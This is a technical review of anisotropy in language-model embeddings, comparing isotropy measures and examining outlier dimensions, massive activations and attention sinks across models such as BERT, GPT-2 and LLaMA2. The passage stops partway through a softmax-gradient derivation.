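A set of points can have equal variance in every direction and still have low intrinsic dimension. Points spread evenly around a circle have equal variance in both directions of the plane, so their IsoScore is 1. Their intrinsic dimension is only 1, however, because a single angle locates each point.

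### A shifted ball and a centred line

Two artificial clouds of points in ten dimensions show where the measures disagree. Both have a total variance of 1. The first is a round ball centred at a distance of 3 from the origin, and the second is a thin line through the origin. The values below assume normally distributed points and a large sample.

| Measure | Perfectly isotropic cloud | Shifted ball | Centred line |
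|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mean-norm ratio | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Partition score | near 1 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Share of first component, mean subtracted | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The ball is highly anisotropic and the line perfectly isotropic when measured by average cosine or mean-norm ratio. The share of the first component, IsoScore and intrinsic dimension give the opposite result. The partition score detects anisotropy in both clouds, but its value for the line depends on the scale, dropping from 0.61 to 0.01 if the line is made three times as long. Centring also affects the first component's share, which for the ball is 0.10 if the mean is subtracted and 0.91 if it is not.

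Real models come close to both extremes. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured 21 left-to-right language models from five families, four of them multilingual and one, OPT, trained mainly on English. They took token vectors for text in ten languages, 10,000 tokens per language, and computed two diagnostics in one layer of each model. They chose the layer where different languages overlapped most, according to one of two overlap scores.

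| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 | 1,024 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 4,096 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 2,048 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 4,096 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 2,048 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, 0.99, but the variance of OPT's vectors is spread over thousands of directions, while nearly all of Qwen3's lies in a plane. (It may even lie along a line, because the minimum possible count of directions was two.) Qwen3's IsoScore at this layer must be below 0.0003. The small amount of variance outside the plane isn't just noise, and ignoring it can make comparisons between languages misleading.

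The number of components needed to explain most of the variance can be high even when one direction dominates, because the remaining variance may be spread almost evenly over many other directions. OPT-6.7B needs 2,144 components for 90% of the variance and 3,477 for 98%, but the first component could still account for up to about 77%.

### How IsoScore's designers tested the older measures

Rudman and colleagues argue that the earlier tools do not measure isotropy at all. They list six properties that a proper measure should have and use artificial data to check each tool against them. In their version, they subtract average cosine from 1, so that a higher score means more isotropic, and divide intrinsic dimension by the number of dimensions available.

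| Required property | IsoScore | Average cosine | Partition score | Intrinsic dimension | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the cloud changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rescaling all variances changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| The score falls to 0 as one variance grows | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Rotating the cloud changes nothing | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
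| The score rises linearly with the dimensions used | yes | no | no | no | no |
| A small odd subgroup does not distort the score | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

For the last property, they combined a line with a noisy sphere and required the score to reflect the proportion of points in each.

Some of the failures are easy to explain. As with the centred line, average cosine does not distinguish a stretched cloud from a round one. Rudman and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional clouds where one variance is 1, 3 or 75 times the other. All three are perfectly isotropic by average cosine, while the IsoScore formula gives 1, 0.6 and 0.03. Intrinsic dimension depends on close neighbours, so stretching a densely sampled cloud hardly changes it. The partition score's failure under rotation is harder to explain, because Z(c) stays the same if c rotates with the data. The failure presumably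 comes from how the score is computed in practice.

IsoScore's passing all six tests is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems, because the tested properties all follow from defining isotropy as equal variance, the definition IsoScore is built on. One test requires that the score stay the same when the whole cloud of embeddings is shifted, so any measure of the cloud's position must fail it. The tests do show that average cosine is a bad measure of how evenly a model uses its dimensions, but average cosine can still reveal a long shared mean vector, which IsoScore cannot detect. Such a mean compresses the cosines between words into a narrow range, which matters to anyone who compares words by cosine.

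The difference is large in GPT-2. On the WikiText-2 corpus, Rudman and colleagues found that the coordinates of its mean vector range from −32.36 to 198.19. A mean that far from zero would make the average cosine similarity high however the embeddings were distributed around it.

### Clusters within the cloud

All these measures can treat a layer's vectors as a single cloud, but the vectors may form separate clusters. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021), Cai, Huang and colleagues divided token vectors into clusters, subtracted each cluster's mean from its members and measured the similarities again. The adjusted vectors were nearly isotropic, although the layer as a whole was not. On this view, the layer's anisotropy results from where the clusters lie, and the vectors within each cluster are spread roughly evenly in all directions around its mean.

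*Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) repeats the test with one vector per invoice text instead of one per token. After centring, these vectors are almost perfectly isotropic too. The result is similar whether the groups are the true invoice categories or clusters found by an algorithm, and the paper takes this as a sign that both groupings cause the anisotropy equally.

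However, clusters almost always pass this test when average cosine is the measure. The n residuals of a centred cluster add up to zero, so the average inner product of two different residuals is exactly −E|r|²/(n − 1), which is close to zero for any large cluster. The average is exactly zero for residuals from two different clusters. Only differences in length can move the average cosine away from zero, so a cluster shaped like a thin line would pass as easily as one shaped like a ball. Rudman and colleagues make the same objection to subtracting the mean of a whole layer. Dividing the invoices into large groups at random would also make them look isotropic, so the success of both groupings is not evidence about the cause.

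Testing whether clusters are round requires a measure of shape. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) computed principal components inside each cluster and found dominant directions that sometimes differ between clusters. This counts against clusters being internally isotropic in Rudman's sense. Cai and colleagues also estimated intrinsic dimension, which centring doesn't affect, but they used it to argue that the vectors occupy fewer dimensions than the space has.

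Clusters can also make a layer anisotropic, even when each one is perfectly round. If two of the ten-dimensional balls from above have their centres a distance of 2 apart, each ball has an IsoScore of 1 but the pair has an IsoScore of 0.23, because the gap between the centres adds variance in only one direction. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, conclude that strict isotropy, as IsoScore measures it, requires the absence of clusters. This is right when there are few clusters, because the centres of c clusters differ in at most c − 1 directions. It doesn't always hold, because the variance would also be perfectly even if every axis had a pair of equal clusters on opposite sides of the origin. A 768-dimensional layer would need 1,536 clusters for this arrangement, so it is unlikely to arise by accident.

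### Profiles across layers and during training

Razzhigaev and colleagues compared encoders, which use the words on both sides of a token, with decoders, which use only the words before it. The encoders included BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and the decoders included GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon. The researchers ran English Wikipedia text through each model, grouped each layer's token vectors into batches of at least 4,096, and averaged the first component's share over the batches.

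In the decoders, this share follows a bell-shaped curve across the layers, peaking in the middle, while in the encoders it is much more uniform.

For GPT-2, the bell shape and Timkey and van Schijndel's average cosines can both be correct, even though the cosines dip in the middle layers and peak in the last. The average cosine depends heavily on the mean vector, but the share of the first component doesn't depend on it. The vectors in GPT-2's middle layers may vary mostly along one direction while having a relatively short mean vector. So the claim that GPT-2 is most anisotropic in its last layer is unclear unless the measure is specified.

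Newer decoders are more alike on the two measures. In the BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models that Holmström and colleagues studied, the average cosine rises quickly after the input, stays high through most of the network and drops sharply in the last two layers. The XGLM models are less regular, and in one of them the average cosine dips to 0.57 in the middle of the network. Some larger Pythia models also depart from the general pattern of high cosines, which matters for explaining what causes anisotropy.

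Razzhigaev and colleagues also measured BLOOM, Pythia and TinyLlama models at different points in training to see how these shapes develop. The share of the first component grew and then levelled off. Intrinsic dimension, averaged over all layers, rose sharply at first and later declined while the models kept improving. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that a model first spreads information over more dimensions and then compresses it into more compact concepts.

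That interpretation is speculative, since a change in intrinsic dimension does not show what the model is compressing. The size of the effect also varies between models with similar numbers of parameters. TinyLlama-1.1B had a higher intrinsic dimension than BLOOM-1.1B, both at its peak and at the end of training. The rise and fall did not track the warm-up period, when the training step size gradually increases, so warm-up is less likely to be the cause.

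Early in training, then, the vectors became more concentrated along one direction while their intrinsic dimension rose. Both changes can happen together because the two measures don't capture a single property called isotropy. A cloud of vectors can stretch along one axis while the arrangement of close neighbours grows more complex.

### What recent studies measured

Recently reported average cosines range from 0.01 to 0.9999. Much of this variation comes from which vectors are measured. An input embedding table contains one static vector per vocabulary item, a hidden state belongs to one token in one layer, and a pooled vector averages the hidden states of a whole text.

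**Token states.** In Holmström and colleagues' study of 21 models, the average cosine between random pairs of token states ranges from 0.86 to 0.99 at the selected layers. The tokens came from a pool of ten languages, so most pairs compared two different languages, yet the two vectors in almost every pair pointed in nearly the same direction. These values describe the selected layers, not the average layer.

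In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured the hidden states of individual words in every layer of several Llama variants. They expected the average cosine to fall when Llama could read in both directions, because Ethayarajh had found BERT less anisotropic than GPT-2. To enable bidirectional reading, the modified models had been further trained to fill in masked tokens, much as BERT was. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the average cosine instead rose in every layer.

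Further training with a contrastive objective, which teaches a model to give matching texts similar vectors and other texts different ones, had mixed effects. The version trained on labelled pairs had the highest average cosines, while the version trained without labels had the lowest, with a downward trend in the later layers. Reading in both directions is therefore not enough to make a model less anisotropic. However, the experiment retrained Llama briefly rather than training a model like BERT from the start, so it doesn't show why the two original designs differ.

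Averaging the token vectors in each text produces pooled vectors that look more anisotropic. If each token vector is the sum of a shared part and an independent residual, and the two have the same average squared length, the average cosine between token vectors is 0.5. Averaging 20 of them leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the average squared length of the residual by 20, which raises the average cosine to about 0.95. Real tokens in a text aren't independent, so the increase is smaller, but anisotropy measured on pooled vectors still isn't comparable with anisotropy measured on token vectors.

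Diera and colleagues made this kind of measurement, since they averaged the token vectors of each code sample. The lowest average cosine in any layer was 0.74 for CodeLlama, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 for StarEncoder. Text-embedding models, which developers train to produce one vector per text, are more varied. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that the isotropy of recent models' vectors varies with the task.

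**Embedding tables.** *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compares the input tables of six open models, ranging from 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The first two columns of figures come from the paper. The last column is the square root of the average cosine, which approximates the mean-norm ratio if the vectors in a table are about equally long.

| Model | Length of mean vector | Average cosine | Approximate mean-norm ratio |
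|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Shravan measures anisotropy by the length of the mean vector and concludes that GPT-OSS-120B has about 60 times as much as the next model, excluding SmolLM2. But this length depends on scale, since multiplying every vector by 100 would make the mean 100 times as long without changing any angles. GPT-OSS's average cosine of 0.05 suggests that its vectors are simply very long, with a typical length of nearly 100, compared with about 1 for Llama. Relative to the typical length of each model's vectors, GPT-OSS's mean is shorter than Llama's and far shorter than SmolLM2's.

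Five of the six tables have average cosines of 0.13 or less, so the input vectors of current models can be close to isotropic by this measure. This is consistent with the average cosine of 0.99 in the middle of Qwen3-8B because the common direction can develop in the layers above the table, as it does in the models whose average cosine rises quickly after the input.

Mamba is a recurrent model that, instead of attention, uses a fixed-size state that it updates with each token. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) compares the raw states of a 130-million-parameter Mamba at the ends of different sentences. It reports an average cosine of 0.9999 over 1,000 random sentence pairs, equivalent to an angle of less than one degree, and 0.9992 over the 1,500 sentence pairs of a similarity benchmark.

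The model's outputs differ from its raw state because Mamba transforms the state before passing it on. When Wagh and Singh averaged the outputs over each sentence, the average cosine was only 0.453 for ten sentences on unrelated topics, but 0.9966 for the benchmark pairs. Part of the gap may arise because the benchmark pairs many sentences for their similar meanings, so its average is not the average cosine for random pairs. Ten sentences are also too few for a reliable estimate.

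Wagh and Singh argue that the raw states are so alike that a classifier receives practically the same input for every sentence. In one test of grammatical acceptability, their classifier put all 1,043 sentences in the same class. Yet a classifier using the same kind of raw state reached 79.0% accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews, against 84.4% with averaged outputs. Although this was a single run, a classifier given a constant input could not have scored much above 50%. The tiny differences between vectors less than a degree or so apart must still have contained usable information.

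## The few dimensions that dominate cosine similarity

A layer's mean vector can be long because all 768 of its coordinates are slightly off zero or because one coordinate is huge. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in BERT, GPT-2 and two related models, between one and five coordinates usually account for most of the average cosine similarity. They called these rogue dimensions. The more common term, outlier dimensions, covers any coordinate with an extreme mean or variance.

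### Splitting a cosine into 768 parts

An inner product is a sum over coordinates, so a cosine is too. For two vectors x and y, coordinate i contributes

CCᵢ(x, y) = xᵢyᵢ / (|x| |y|)

and the contributions of all the coordinates add up to cos(x, y). Averaging each contribution over many random pairs of tokens shows how much of the layer's average cosine comes from each coordinate.

Suppose one of a layer's 768 coordinates is 30 for every token, while the other 767 vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product of two random tokens' vectors is 900 on average, all of it from the constant coordinate. The average squared length is 900 + 767 = 1,667, so the expected cosine is about 900/1,667 = 0.54. This is close to the value in the middle layers of GPT-2, even though the other 767 coordinates in this example are perfectly isotropic.

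The large coordinate is the same for every token in this example, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. Nearly all pairs have a cosine between 0.50 and 0.58, and the differences among them come from the other coordinates. If the large coordinate is instead 20 for half of the tokens and 40 for the other half, the average cosine is 0.34 for two tokens with a 20, 0.68 for two with a 40, and 0.48 for a mixed pair. The other 767 coordinates typically change these values by only about 0.02, so the cosine depends almost entirely on which group each token belongs to.

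### How much the top dimensions contribute

Timkey and van Schijndel drew their 500,000 token pairs from 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They ran the text through 12-layer versions of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, a transformer that learns to predict words in random order. They also included word2vec and GloVe for comparison.

They also tested whether the top dimension accounts for the differences in cosine similarity between pairs. They deleted the coordinate with the largest average contribution, recomputed all the cosines, and squared the correlation between the old and new values. The last column below shows the result, which is the share of the variance in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates can explain.

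| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top dimension | Share from top three | Variance explained without top dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 56.6% |
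| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12.4% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 98.7% |

If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the average cosine similarity. In BERT's layer 11, one coordinate supplies 88%, and deleting it almost completely changes which pairs count as similar. GPT-2's last layer depends on several coordinates. The cosines keep 82% of their variance when one is removed but only 23% when three are.

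In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were exactly 180 for every token, the average cosine would be about 0.99. Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.88, so the coordinate must vary a lot from token to token.

Some of the published correlations look like copying errors. In every layer of all four transformers, the values after deleting three dimensions are identical to those after deleting five, and the values for RoBERTa and XLNet are the same for cosine similarity as for Euclidean distance. The 4.6% for BERT's layer 11 has neither problem.

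### Self-similarity without the top five

Timkey and van Schijndel then repeated Ethayarajh's measurements after deleting the five dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine in each layer. The average cosine of random pairs was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model, and the models' profiles became much more alike. Deleting the top contributors is bound to lower the average, but not necessarily by this much. In word2vec, the top three dimensions contribute less than 8% of the average cosine.

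Self-similarity stayed high in all layers, even the last layer of GPT-2, where Ethayarajh had found a word's vectors barely more alike than those of random words. That earlier result was partly due to the low ceiling on adjusted self-similarity in that layer. Without the five coordinates, the ceiling is at least 0.75, and the vectors keep much of a word's identity. Intra-sentence similarity now rose steadily with depth in all four models.

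Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of a few coordinates rather than a property of the whole space. This goes slightly too far, because an average cosine of up to 0.25 is still well above the zero expected if the embeddings were isotropic.

### Position 0 and the full stop

Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of each layer's highest-variance coordinate for 10,000 tokens to see what the outlier dimensions respond to. The values often formed separate peaks, one of which came from tokens at position 0, the start of the input, or from full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens at position 0 had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with about 0.6 for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

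With 128-token passages, fewer than 2% of random pairs include a token from position 0, so these tokens can't explain the high average cosine, but they can dominate measures of spread. Timkey and van Schijndel used Euclidean distance and deleted the highest-variance coordinates from GPT-2's layer 8. The remaining coordinates explained 99% of the variation in distances after one deletion, but less than 1% after three. This is probably because several coordinates take extreme values on the same few tokens, so any one of them is enough to set those tokens apart.

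### Do the predictions depend on them?

A coordinate could dominate the cosine because it dominates what the model does. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate of one layer to zero and comparing the model's predicted probabilities with the original ones. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

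I(i, ℓ) = average over inputs of KL(original predictions ‖ predictions with coordinate i of layer ℓ set to 0)

They zeroed each coordinate in the last four layers of each model and measured how 10,000 predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. BERT showed a smaller mismatch between the coordinates' influence on cosine similarity and their influence on predictions.

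A coordinate of the final vector can be very large and still have little effect on the model's predictions. A coordinate with value x adds x · w to the score of a vocabulary item, where w is the item's entry for that coordinate in the output matrix. If w is nearly the same for all items, every score shifts by nearly the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shared shift.

However, the result is easy to overstate. Timkey and van Schijndel plot each coordinate's share of the total influence. With 768 coordinates, even one with ten times the average influence would have a share of only 1.3%. They also note that zeroing an outlier dimension often changes the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one.

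### Standardization and human similarity ratings

The remedy they recommend is standardization. For each coordinate, compute the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ over a large sample of tokens, and replace xᵢ with

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Standardizing gives every coordinate mean 0 and variance 1, so none can dominate just because its values are large. In the example where one coordinate is 20 or 40, those values become −1 and 1, and the coordinate has the same weight as each of the other 767.

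To check whether standardization gives better similarities, they compared cosines with human ratings of word pairs from four standard datasets. The ratings are for words without context, so they averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. The comparison covered 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs. Standardization improved agreement with the ratings in nearly every layer of every model, except the early layers of BERT. It also worked better overall than the alternatives, which included removing the top principal components.

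Subtracting the mean alone also helped, except in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates have such high variance that they dominate the cosine even after centring. Replacing each vector's values with their ranks improved the agreement in all layers, though often by less than standardization did.

After standardization, the later layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers or better. Earlier studies had found that the last layers represented word meaning poorly, but this result suggests that the outlier dimensions were hiding the information about meaning in those layers. The test used only averaged vectors, so it does not show whether the later layers distinguish the senses of a word in context.

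### Normalization weights

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) traced BERT's outlier dimensions to the learned scale γ and offset β of layer normalization. An extreme β shifts a coordinate for every token, which lengthens the mean vector, and an extreme γ magnifies the coordinate's variation across tokens.

Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates where both γ and β were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. The base version of BERT had two, numbers 308 and 381. Setting both weights to zero in all 12 layers disables a coordinate at a cost of 24 parameters, out of 110 million in the model. The damage was severe:

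| Model | Loss, intact | Most damaging outlier disabled | All outliers disabled | Same number of random coordinates disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 3.33 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 5.23 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

The loss is the cross-entropy on masked words, where lower is better. On MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, disabling both outliers lowered a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy by about 28 points. But when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them before fine-tuning, the model lost at most 2.9 points on any task they tried. The fine-tuned model depends on the outliers, but BERT can learn the tasks almost as well without them.

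The numbering of the outlier coordinates is arbitrary. Published BERT models with the same architecture have outliers in different coordinates, and retraining a model changes which coordinates they appear in.

### Position embeddings or word frequency?

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao suspected that the outlier coordinates came from the position vectors that BERT and RoBERTa add to their input. The most extreme coordinate in their copy of BERT, number 557, also had the lowest value in the vector for the first position. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 had the largest value in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth position on. To test the link, they trained two RoBERTa models from scratch, one with position vectors and one without, and only the model with position vectors developed outliers.

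This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model without position vectors could not use word order and barely learned its task. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words it chose among for each gap, was 354, against 4.3 for the other model. The outliers may have been absent because the model was poor. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that zeroing the outlier coordinates in BERT's input did not remove the distortion in later layers. The trained network can therefore produce outliers without extreme input values, although such values may have helped to create the outliers during training.

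Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, proposed token frequency as another source of the outliers. They found that the size of BERT's two outlier coordinates correlates with how often a token occurs in text like BERT's training data, far more strongly than the size of random coordinates does. The correlation for coordinate 381 was highest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the coordinate also did the most harm. Coordinate 308 correlated most strongly with frequency in the early layers, but disabling it did the most harm near the output. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that position and frequency may both play a role.

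They then trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. Two versions changed how often a separator token appeared, and the third also replaced many frequent words with random rare ones. The table gives the accuracy on MNLI.

| Training text | Intact model | Most damaging outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
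| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Separator after every sentence, frequent words often replaced | 76.8 | 74.4 |

The third model supports the frequency account, since flattening the word frequencies nearly removed the damage. The second model fits it less well, because disabling its outlier did more harm even though its separator was about ten times rarer. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more heavily on its only outlier. They also note that the random replacements made the third model worse, which could have weakened the effect. Because each condition had only one training run, frequency is a plausible but unproven contributing cause.

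### What a single outlier can tell a classifier

Outlier dimensions can also carry information about a task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five two-way classification tasks. For each fine-tuned model, they then classified sentences by checking only whether the coordinate with the highest variance was above or below a threshold.

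In GPT-2, this rule reached an average accuracy of 79.7%, close to the full model's 81.9%. On film reviews, the difference was less than 0.1 points. The rule worked much worse for BERT (69.4% against 83.6%) and RoBERTa (71.2% against 88.2%). GPT-2's largest variance was about 3,500, compared with about 5 for BERT.

Fine-tuning on a two-way task pushes the two classes apart, and any coordinate in which they end up far enough apart can separate them, so an outlier that does so is not necessarily where the knowledge resides. BERT's fifth-largest outlier solved QNLI with a performance loss of only 0.56%, compared with about 22% for the largest. The result does show that outlier dimensions are not always noise. Rudman and colleagues also found that GPT-2's top three outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning reuses existing high-variance coordinates.

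### Massive activations and attention sinks

Some extreme values occur on only a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied values above 100 that are at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, these values occurred in two coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. In GPT-2 they occur only on the first token, which fits the near-identical vectors that Timkey and van Schijndel found at position 0.

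Massive activations differ from outlier dimensions in the usual sense, which are extreme for a large share of tokens. Sun and colleagues used an earlier definition of this kind and found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in a larger LLaMA2 model, none of which contained a massive activation.

Although rare, massive activations can dominate the variance of a layer. Suppose a coordinate is 2,600 for the first token of every 128-token passage and 0 for the rest. Its variance is then about 52,000. If each of the layer's other 4,095 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances total about 1,000, so the coordinate with the massive activation accounts for 98% of the layer's variance. Massive activations appear abruptly in an early layer and fade in the last few, which could explain why Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the first component's share of the variance peaks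 in the middle of GPT-2 and other decoders.

Sun and colleagues tested what the values do by changing them in the layer where they first appear. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B made its perplexity infinite and cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead changed almost nothing. The values therefore work like built-in constants that the model needs in order to perform well.

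Massive activations act as constants that affect attention. After they appear, later tokens give most of their attention to the tokens that carry them, called attention sinks. Attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token holds useful information, and a sink with a fixed vector is a harmless place for it. When Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit constants in the attention calculation, massive activations no longer developed.

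Many of BERT's attention calculations similarly focus on the separator and punctuation. In an example from layer 10, Puccetti and colleagues found that this focus disappeared when they disabled the outlier dimensions.

### The current explanation

Several papers from 2026 explain how these values arise and why they attract attention. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that, across model families, massive activations emerge in one layer from the combined effect of its normalization and feed-forward weights. Residual connections then carry them to later layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the trigger to a single coordinate of that feed-forward block's input. When this coordinate is large enough, or small enough in some models, the block's output contains massive activations.

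*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the next step. Many current models normalize a vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates. If one of 4,096 coordinates is 2,600, the divisor is at least 2,600/64, or about 41, and an ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.005. The vector entering attention is then almost the same whatever the token was, which makes it suitable as a sink.

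According to the conference abstract of *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the two phenomena occur together because current models normalize the input to each part of a layer, as GPT-2 does. Without that arrangement, one can occur without the other.

Experiments summarized in *S2D* (2026) suggest that the extreme values line up with single coordinates because of Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Models trained with Adam developed far stronger outliers than models trained with plain gradient descent. When researchers rotated the coordinate system that Adam used, the outliers disappeared without any loss of performance.

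But Adam does not make outliers inevitable. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use outliers to rescale their other coordinates through normalization, as in the calculation above. Models with an explicit mechanism for this rescaling had much smaller activations, though they were also trained with Adam. Together, the findings suggest that models benefit from a constant or a way to rescale, and that training with Adam tends to concentrate it in a few coordinates. This is the best-supported account so far, but most of the evidence comes from large decoders, not BERT.

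Outliers in the last layer seem to have another function, which is to raise the scores of very common tokens such as "the" and "in". In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues examined the last layer of eight decoders for coordinates that are extreme for at least half of all inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 of them. The outliers raised the scores of common tokens in five of the models. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outliers contributed about as much to these scores as the other 5,084 coordinates combined.

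Setting those 36 coordinates to zero cut Pythia's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Zeroing random coordinates made no noticeable difference. Puccetti and colleagues had found the opposite in BERT, whose predictions shifted toward common words without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues attributed this to differences in the type of model and the criteria for choosing the coordinates. Puccetti and colleagues also disabled the outliers in every layer, which disrupts the whole computation, not just the final scores.

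### Why some removals are harmless and others ruinous

The experiments seem to disagree about whether models need their outlier dimensions, but they removed different things.

| Study | Model | What was removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | BERT | Outlier, from finished vectors | Accuracy of simple classifiers falls by at most 0.5 points |
| Timkey and van Schijndel | GPT-2, 12 layers | One coordinate in the last layer | Predictions barely change |
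| Kovaleva and colleagues | GPT-2, 770 million parameters | One coordinate in all layers | Loss rises from 3.0 to 3.2 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | The same GPT-2 | Six coordinates in all layers | Perplexity rises more than 300-fold |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | BERT-base | Two coordinates in the last layer | Little disruption |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | BERT-base | Two coordinates in all layers | Loss rises from 2.30 to 4.53 |
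| Macocco and colleagues | Pythia-12B | 36 coordinates in the last layer | Accuracy falls from 43.0% to 34.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | Four single values in layer 2 | Perplexity becomes infinite |

The damage from removing outlier coordinates depends mostly on the layer. Removing both from BERT's last layer does little harm, but the damage grows as Kovaleva and colleagues also remove them from earlier layers. Removing a coordinate from an earlier layer changes the input to every later attention calculation, while removing it from the last layer can only change the final scores. Timkey and van Schijndel tested only the last four layers, one at a time, so their result doesn't show that GPT-2 would work without these coordinates in every layer.

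Their method may also have disrupted GPT-2 less than BERT. They zeroed a coordinate through its normalization weights. In BERT, normalization produces the layer's output, so this removes the coordinate from everything that follows. GPT-2 normalizes only the input to each sublayer, so below the last layer the same change presumably removes the coordinate from one sublayer's input but leaves it in the running sum that the other sublayers read.

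Removing one coordinate barely affects GPT-2, but removing six raises its perplexity 300-fold, which makes sense if several of them serve the same function. That rise corresponds to an increase in loss of about 5.7, more than twice the increase in BERT. GPT-2 is therefore less robust than the single-coordinate tests suggest.

The effect of removing outliers also differs between models. Of the eight decoders that Macocco and colleagues tested, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B lost less than half a point of accuracy without their last-layer outliers. In OPT-13B, the outliers' contributions to the scores of its favoured token nearly cancel out, so these extreme values have almost no effect.

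Setting a coordinate to zero removes both its average value and its variation. In LLaMA2-7B, only losing the average hurt the model. A large constant can be essential to the model and still be useless for comparing words, because it raises the cosine of every pair that shares it. Standardizing the finished vectors removes the constant from the comparison without changing the model. Kovaleva and colleagues did not try replacing BERT's outliers with their averages, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from losing a constant and how much from losing information about the text.

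## Why representations become anisotropic

Researchers have proposed several causes of anisotropy, some acting on the embedding table and others on the hidden states. The two are linked because many models use weight tying, meaning that the same table turns tokens into input vectors and scores the next token at the output. A cause that acts on the table at the output therefore also changes layer 0.

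### Rare words and the softmax

The oldest explanation starts from the gradient of the output softmax. Let h be the hidden vector at the top of the model and e_i the output embedding of vocabulary item i. The item's probability is

p_i = exp(e_i · h) / Σⱼ exp(e_j · h)

If the correct token is t, the loss is

L = −log p_t = −e_t · h + log Σⱼ exp(e_j · h)

Differentiating the first term with respect to e_i gives −h if i is the target and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the second gives p_i h. Together,

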